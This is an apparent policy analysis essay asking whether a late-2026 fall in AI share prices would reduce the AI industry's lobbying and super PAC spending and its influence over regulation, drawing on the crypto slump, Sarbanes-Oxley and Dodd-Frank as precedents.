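The closest precedent is the cryptocurrency industry. Bitcoin fell from nearly $69,000 in November 2021 to about $16,000 a year later, and the crypto exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11, 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the largest donors in that year's midterms, giving about $40 million in disclosed gifts, mostly to Democrats. His giving stopped when FTX collapsed, and politicians faced pressure to return the money, which prosecutors later showed he had taken from customers.

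Company lobbying held up much better. OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics, found that the crypto industry's federal lobbying spending rose from less than $10 million in 2021 to around $20 million in 2022, and rose again in 2023. Coinbase, the largest US exchange, kept lobbying even though it lost $2.6 billion in 2022 and laid off about a fifth of its staff in January 2023.

Regulators had given these companies a strong reason to keep spending on lobbying. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought 46 crypto enforcement actions in 2023, up from 30 the year before, according to the consulting firm Cornerstone Research. In June it sued Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, and Coinbase on consecutive days. In November Binance pleaded guilty to criminal charges and agreed to pay $4.3 billion. The SEC's lawsuit threatened Coinbase's main business, so a friendlier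 law from Congress would have been worth far more to the company than the cost of lobbying.

Fairshake, the super PAC that Leading the Future later copied, came out of that year. It announced in December 2023 that it had $78 million. It and its affiliates raised more than $200 million for the 2024 elections, mainly from Coinbase, the crypto company Ripple and Andreessen Horowitz. The network spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary and about $40 million against Sherrod Brown in Ohio, and both lost. Candidates it supported won 53 of 58 races, though many were favourites anyway, as in 2026.

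But crypto prices had recovered by then. Bitcoin was above $40,000 when Fairshake announced its first $78 million, and it reached a record in March 2024. The industry's donors were at their poorest in late 2022 and early 2023, just after one federal election and long before the next, so nobody found out whether they would have paid for a campaign during the slump. AI donors now have a similar gap before the next regular congressional elections in November 2028. If AI shares recover by then, a crash in 2026 may have little effect on election spending.

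### The fall in AI shares since October 2026

AI shares peaked in early October 2026. From October 6 to November 20, Nvidia's shares fell 47.5%, erasing more than $2.5 trillion in market value (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). The technology-heavy Nasdaq fell 17.9% and the broader S&P 500 fell 11.6%. Investors were worried about tighter credit, whether AI companies could sustain their spending, and a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Nvidia still reported runaway demand for its chips and raised its revenue forecast.

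Anthropic went public in the middle of this, on November 19, at $83 a share. The shares reached $115.10 that day and closed at $88.91 the next. By November 24 they were trading below the offer price, according to Dina's *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time* (2026). They hit a low of $73.85 on November 25, then recovered to a record close of $121.04 on December 3, according to 快科技's *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026).

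Anthropic's offering consisted of about 980 million shares, worth about $81 billion at the offer price. Some of that money may have gone to existing shareholders, but a tenth of it would pay for a thousand years of the company's federal lobbying at the mid-2026 rate.

Tech stocks fell sharply again on Friday, December 4, after reports that OpenAI's growth had stalled. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Nvidia lost 7.8%, the software company Oracle 9.5% and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, 12.2%, while Anthropic gained 4.1% (Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Drops 586 Points as Tech Stocks Sink*). Nvidia had recovered slightly from its November low but was still 43% below its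 October peak of $243.37, according to *Nvidia-Aktie 43% unter Allzeithoch* (2026).

The damage has mostly stayed within the AI sector. On December 4, more S&P 500 companies rose than fell, according to the Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026). US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, but unemployment fell to 4%, and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates the following week.

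The largest political spenders have done fairly well so far. Meta's shares lost only 0.3% on December 4, as APA reported in *US-Börsen mit deutlichen Abschlägen am Freitag* (2026). Anthropic, Public First's main backer, has a record share price, which puts it in a stronger position than OpenAI, where Brockman's money is. Anthropic's staff may have to wait before they can give much more, since companies that go public usually bar employees from selling shares for up to six months.

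Andreessen and Horowitz's firm has invested heavily in crypto as well as AI, and Bitcoin fell below $50,000 on December 4, its lowest price in more than two years. A long slump in both sectors would test their willingness to donate in a way that 2022 did not.

### When the filings will show it

No federal lobbying report yet covers the fall in AI shares. The latest ones run to the end of September, a week before Nvidia's peak. Reports for October to December are due on January 20, 2027.

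A small drop in those reports would be weak evidence that a downturn had reduced spending, since lobbying spending by Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic also dipped at the end of 2025, when AI was booming. Reports for the first quarter of 2027, due on April 20, should be more informative because companies will have set new annual budgets. Nvidia may spend more on lobbying regardless of its share price, because senators have questioned Huang about chips that ended up in China and the SEC is investigating the company's accounting.

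Super PACs' post-election reports were due on December 3 and cover the period up to November 23. That period includes the worst of the autumn's fall, but also the end of the campaign, when donors had other reasons to give. Year-end reports are due on January 31, 2027, and will probably show few donations, as is normal after an election.

A better test will be whether Andreessen and Horowitz give again in the first half of 2027. Their second round of gifts came nine months before the midterms, so a long gap in giving would be a change from the last cycle. A super PAC that files twice a year must report such gifts by July 31, and one that files monthly must report them sooner. The networks' non-profits disclose even later. Their tax returns for 2026 are due in May 2027, or November with an extension, and the public versions leave out donors' names.

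## Would a downturn reduce the industry's influence over AI rules?

Lawmakers listen to AI companies partly because the companies employ people, account for much of the country's recent economic growth and know the technology better than most officials do. A slump could change how much these factors matter in Washington even if the companies kept up all their political donations. Ellen and some other critics expect a slump to weaken the industry politically, while others fear the government would become more protective of it.

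### A chance to pass new rules

In *After the AI Crash*, Asad Ramzanali (2026) urged Congress to prepare reforms before a crash. Ramzanali directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research group, and he worries about the gap between spending and sales. J.P. Morgan analysts expected $5 trillion of investment in AI infrastructure over five years and thought it would take $650 billion in annual revenue to justify it. OpenAI and Anthropic had about $17 billion in combined revenue in 2025. Their sales have grown quickly since, but the gap is still wide.

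He describes two kinds of crash. One would mostly stay within the AI sector, like the dot-com bust of 2000. Large tech companies would stop building data centres, lay off workers and cut research, and some of the indebted firms that rent computing to them would fail.

The other kind would spread to the whole economy, as the housing crash did in 2008. Investment funds, rather than banks, have lent much of the money for data centres, and some of what they lend comes from pensions, life insurance and retirement accounts. AI, chip and cloud companies also own stakes in one another, so trouble at one could quickly spread to the rest. So far, the falls in share prices in late 2026 look more like the first kind. Economists still disagree about how badly a full AI bust would hurt the economy, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in Political Wire's *What an AI Bust Could Mean for the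 Economy* (2026).

Ramzanali wants the bills drafted early because Congress tends to use whatever is ready in an emergency. He told Hendrix (2026), in *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*, that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau was created after the 2008 crisis partly because Elizabeth Warren, then a law professor, had proposed such an agency in a journal article before the crisis. Much of the discussion of other ideas, such as letting post offices offer bank accounts, came about five years too late.

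His main proposals are:

- limits on AI suppliers investing in their own customers, more disclosure of debt, and prosecution of any fraud
- a public cloud computing service, using data centres that failed companies leave behind, and public money for AI research
- more generous unemployment insurance and a government jobs programme for tech workers
- a law separating AI development from data centre ownership, modelled on the 1933 Glass-Steagall Act, which separated ordinary banking from investment banking
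- a new agency for AI and digital markets, and a ban on using surveillance of individuals to target advertising or set prices and wages.

Most of Ramzanali's proposals concern finance, market power and jobs. Congress could pass nearly all of them without requiring any company to test its models for dangerous abilities. Passing the whole list after a crash might therefore do little for people who want stronger AI safety laws, unless the new agency took up the subject.

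Research on business lobbying gives some support to the idea that a crash would help reformers. Pepper Culpepper (2010) found that companies have less influence over an issue the more the public cares about it. If few voters are following a bill, a politician risks little by accepting the lobbyists' version. Culpepper drew this mainly from rules on company takeovers in Europe and Japan, which are quite different from AI rules. But the moratorium's defeat fits the finding, since it came during a boom, after opponents had made the issue public.

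A crash would put AI companies in the news, but it might crowd out coverage of AI rules, because people who had lost jobs or savings would want help with those losses first. Voters could be furious with Nvidia and still ignore a bill on how soon developers must report a safety incident. Lobbyists might have as much influence over such a bill as they did before the crash.

### A reason to protect the industry

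Matthew Scherer expects AI companies to ask for public money if the boom ends. In the Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, he points to two statements from November 2025. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for AI investment, then backed down after a public outcry. Later that month David Sacks, the White House AI adviser at the time, wrote that AI investment accounted for half of economic growth and added, "We can't afford to go backwards." Sacks denied supporting a bailout.

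Scherer uses a definition of bailouts that includes relief from taxes or other legal obligations. By that definition, a law exempting struggling AI companies from state regulation would be a bailout, even though it would cost the Treasury nothing. In a downturn, supporters of the preemption bills that Congress has refused to pass could reintroduce them as emergency help for the economy.

Ramzanali told Hendrix that he worries about a "slow bailout" through tax breaks and overpriced government contracts. Between 30 and 40 states already give tax breaks for data centres. AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* argues that the bailout has already begun, citing federal investments in AI companies, tax credits and faster government purchases of AI. But the government was doing these things while the industry was thriving, so they are better described as subsidies, and they show how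 much help the industry could get without needing a rescue.

Scherer thinks politicians have good reason to refuse a bailout, since AI companies and data centres are unpopular. Jeff Hauser and Dylan Gyauch-Lewis of the Revolving Door Project, a group that monitors corporate influence on the executive branch, warn Democrats about the political risk of a bailout in The American Prospect's *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* (2026). President George W. Bush signed the 2008 bank rescue, but a Pew survey found that 47% of people thought it came from the Obama administration. Wall Street then spent heavily to replace Obama with Mitt Romney in 2012.

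Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis see the same ingratitude in the crypto industry. The Biden administration protected depositors at Silicon Valley Bank, including crypto firms, when the bank failed in March 2023, and the industry spent large sums against Democrats the following year. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis exaggerate when they call this record spending to elect Donald Trump, since Fairshake stayed out of the presidential race and supported candidates from both parties. Still, lawmakers who rescue an industry may not get its support at the next election.

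The political scientist David Vogel argued more generally in *Fluctuating Fortunes* that companies have the most political power when their economic power is under threat, according to Kirkus Reviews (1989). Consumer and environmental groups won a series of pollution and safety laws after the boom of the 1960s. Then the oil embargo of 1973 began a long period of weak growth. Companies hired lobbyists and set up political action committees, and the government softened environmental and car safety rules to help struggling carmakers and steelmakers.

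The dates don't fit the theory perfectly. In an earlier article, *The Power of Business in America* (1983), Vogel himself wrote that business influence probably reached its lowest point during the recession of 1974–75. Its big victories came in 1977 and 1978, after the recession. Gregory Elinson's *Shifting Coalitions* (2015) recounts how business groups defeated a proposed consumer protection agency and a labour law bill, and won lower taxes on capital gains. Companies seem to have lost influence in the slump and gained it during the disappointing recovery, once they had built up their lobbying. AI companies have already built up theirs, so they might gain influence sooner.

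In a 1977 essay that Jacobin republished as *The Ruling Class Does Not Rule*, the sociologist Fred Block argued that business influences governments mainly because they need private investment. He called lobbying and donations "the icing on the cake". He reasoned that if companies invest less, tax revenue falls, unemployment rises and voters blame whoever is in office. Officials therefore avoid policies that might frighten investors, even if no lobbyist has asked them to.

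Sacks's post about economic growth relied on this fear. Local officials have similar reasons to be careful. Loudoun County in Virginia collects $1.4 billion a year in taxes from data centres, Ramzanali told Hendrix, and no super PAC could offer a county government anything comparable.

But Block thought the threat stopped working in a serious depression. Investment has already collapsed by then, so officials have less to lose by offending investors. The public is also demanding action. His main American example was the New Deal of the 1930s. When the economy recovers, business confidence matters again and companies regain much of their power.

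Vogel and Block can both be right if the industry's influence depends on how deep the slump is. After a moderate fall, AI companies could still threaten to cancel hundreds of billions of dollars of planned investment, which lawmakers would be anxious to keep. The companies would have much less investment to withhold after a collapse. A crash confined to AI shares might therefore give the industry a stronger argument against regulation than the boom did.

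### Which rules would become easier to pass?

Critics of AI companies want different things, so a crash would help some more than others. In *Bubble Politics*, written after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Anton Leicht expected AI progress to survive a burst bubble. He thought the biggest developers were better protected than most of the sector, and that investors had already committed most of the money for the next few years of computing. He worried that policymakers would take falling prices as proof that AI had never been very important.

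The industry's supporters would lose credibility first because they had made the biggest promises. Environmentalists, unions and copyright holders who lost earlier fights over AI policy would say the downturn had proved them right.

People who want rules against catastrophic risks, such as humans losing control of very powerful AI systems, would lose credibility too, because their case depends on persuading lawmakers that AI will soon become much more capable. Leicht thought their position was already weak because the right disliked regulation and the left distrusted predictions from Silicon Valley. He expected populists in both parties to benefit, since their case for cracking down on tech companies doesn't depend on predictions about AI.

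Ellen has conceded that rules aimed at advanced AI would be harder to win after a crash. But the artists, workers and environmentalists he is counting on object to AI systems that already exist. A musician suing over copied songs has the same case whether AI shares are up or down. So does a town that objects to a data centre's demand for electricity, although fewer new data centres may be built.

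Scherer's own writing suggests that Leicht was right to worry. In another essay, *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, Scherer criticised Senator Bernie Sanders for taking warnings about superintelligent AI seriously. Scherer thinks such warnings help the industry sell its products. His evidence that AI can't do most of what its makers promise is out of date, but a crash would make the argument sound more convincing. Some of the people best prepared to take advantage of a crash may want catastrophic risk dropped from the discussion.

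### Accounting reform after Enron and WorldCom

Congress has previously tightened the rules on an industry after a crash. The dot-com bust is the closest match to an AI downturn in size and subject, but the law that followed it dealt with accounting.

In 2000 SEC chair Arthur Levitt tried to restrict accounting firms from selling consulting services to companies they audited, because he feared that an auditor earning large consulting fees would be slow to challenge a client. The big firms lobbied against him, with help from members of Congress. By November the Nasdaq had fallen by more than a third from its March peak, but the firms still got most of what they wanted. The rule the SEC adopted that month let them keep much of the consulting business, provided their clients disclosed the fees.

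Enron, an energy company that had hidden debts and inflated its profits, went bankrupt in December 2001. The House passed a fairly mild accounting bill in April 2002 by 334 votes to 90. On June 18, the Senate Banking Committee approved a stricter bill from Senator Paul Sarbanes by 17 to 4, but its prospects were uncertain. A week later the telephone company WorldCom admitted that it had disguised $3.8 billion of expenses.

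The Senate passed Sarbanes's bill 97 to 0 on July 15. On July 25 the House passed the final version 423 to 3 and the Senate passed it 99 to 0, and Bush signed it five days later. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act set up a board to oversee auditors, banned them from selling most consulting services to audit clients and made chief executives vouch for their companies' accounts. Congress later exempted many smaller and newly listed companies from one of the act's most expensive requirements, an outside audit of their financial controls.

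This case supports Ramzanali's advice about preparation, since Sarbanes had a bill ready when WorldCom admitted its fraud. The frauds helped reformers much more than the crash did. Share prices had been falling for more than two years before Congress acted, and Congress moved fastest in the five weeks after WorldCom's admission.

People who wanted to regulate the internet itself gained little from the dot-com crash. The Federal Trade Commission asked Congress for an online privacy law in May 2000, near the top of the market, but dropped the request in October 2001 under a new chairman. The change of administration probably explains the reversal more than the crash does, but the crash wasn't enough to get a privacy law passed.

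### The 2008 financial crisis

In the 2008 financial crisis, the bank rescue came before new regulation. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on September 15, the Bush administration asked Congress for $700 billion to stabilise the banks. The House rejected the plan on September 29 by 228 votes to 205, and the Dow Jones share index fell 778 points that day. The Senate passed a revised bill on October 1 by 74 to 25. The House accepted it on October 3 by 263 to 171, after dozens of members changed their votes. Scherer is right that bailouts are unpopular, but Congress passed this one despite its unpopularity.

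Reform did not become law until July 2010. The Dodd-Frank Act created Warren's consumer bureau, limited banks' trading for their own profit and regulated more of the trade in derivatives, the financial contracts that had spread losses between firms. It passed the House by 237 to 192 and the Senate by 60 to 39.

Public anger had faded by then, and Culpepper told Matt Grossmann in *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (2026) that Senator Carl Levin deserved much of the credit for reviving it. Levin's staff read some two million emails from the investment bank Goldman Sachs and found employees describing an investment they were selling to clients as a "shitty deal". Levin repeatedly read the phrase out at a hearing on April 27, 2010. Republicans had been blocking the bill in the Senate, but they gave up within days because none of them wanted to be seen defending Goldman. It helped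 that the SEC had sued the bank for fraud eleven days before the hearing, and that Democrats held 59 of the 100 Senate seats, close to the 60 votes they needed.

Dodd-Frank left roughly 400 detailed rules for regulators to write, which got far less public attention. The limits on banks' trading for their own accounts weren't final until December 2013. The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's biggest business lobby, had worked on the derivatives provisions since 2009. Elinson writes that in 2011 the Chamber and another business group persuaded a federal appeals court to overturn an SEC rule that would have helped shareholders replace company directors.

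In 2018 Congress exempted many medium-sized banks from Dodd-Frank's strictest requirements, by 67 votes to 31 in the Senate and 258 to 159 in the House. One of them was Silicon Valley Bank, which failed five years later. Culpepper told Grossmann that he expects rules to erode like this after any scandal, as companies slowly win back what they lost. But most of Dodd-Frank survived, and the industry never got back the rules it had in 2007.

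### How an AI slump would differ

A fall in AI shares might not reveal any wrongdoing. Culpepper and his co-author Taeku Lee surveyed nearly 70,000 people, with experiments in six countries. Lee told Grossmann they found that people who had read news about a real corporate scandal were more likely to support regulating companies. Investors who paid too much for Nvidia shares, by contrast, may lose money without anyone having cheated them, and a Senate committee would struggle to justify a hearing on those losses alone.

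An accounting scandal is still possible. Scherer accuses AI companies of deceptive accounting, and the SEC is investigating Nvidia's accounting. If investigators found a fraud on the scale of WorldCom's, Congress might well respond, but most likely with rules on accounting and chip sales. Evidence that a company had hidden a dangerous model failure would help safety advocates more, and it could emerge without a market crash.

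AI progress need not slow down either. When Leicht was writing, many people were disappointed with GPT-5, so talk of a bubble and doubts about the technology reinforced each other. In the autumn of 2026, AI models kept improving while AI shares fell. Lawmakers who can see that have less reason to judge AI by share prices, which makes Leicht's fears for safety rules somewhat less likely to come true. Those fears would be more plausible if a shortage of money delayed new models for a year or two.

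AI companies also have a weaker claim to an emergency rescue than banks did. Depositors can empty a bank in days, and one bank's failure can start a run on others. Ramzanali pointed out to Hendrix that nobody keeps their savings at OpenAI. In Ramzanali's economy-wide scenario, the pressure for a rescue would come from pension funds and insurers that had lent to data centres. The government could protect those lenders and let the AI companies' shareholders lose their money. Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis note that the data centres and models would still exist after a bankruptcy.

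The balance of power in Washington would make it easier to protect the AI industry than to restrict it. Democrats control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but Trump can veto their bills until January 2029, so a tough AI bill would need his signature or two-thirds of both chambers. Bush signed the accounting law of 2002 after almost every member of Congress had voted for it, and no AI bill has close to that much support. The administration could help the industry through contracts and existing loan programmes without a new law.

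State legislatures could still pass more AI laws without Trump's signature if AI shares slumped. A slump might make some of them hesitate, particularly where data centres pay a large share of local taxes.
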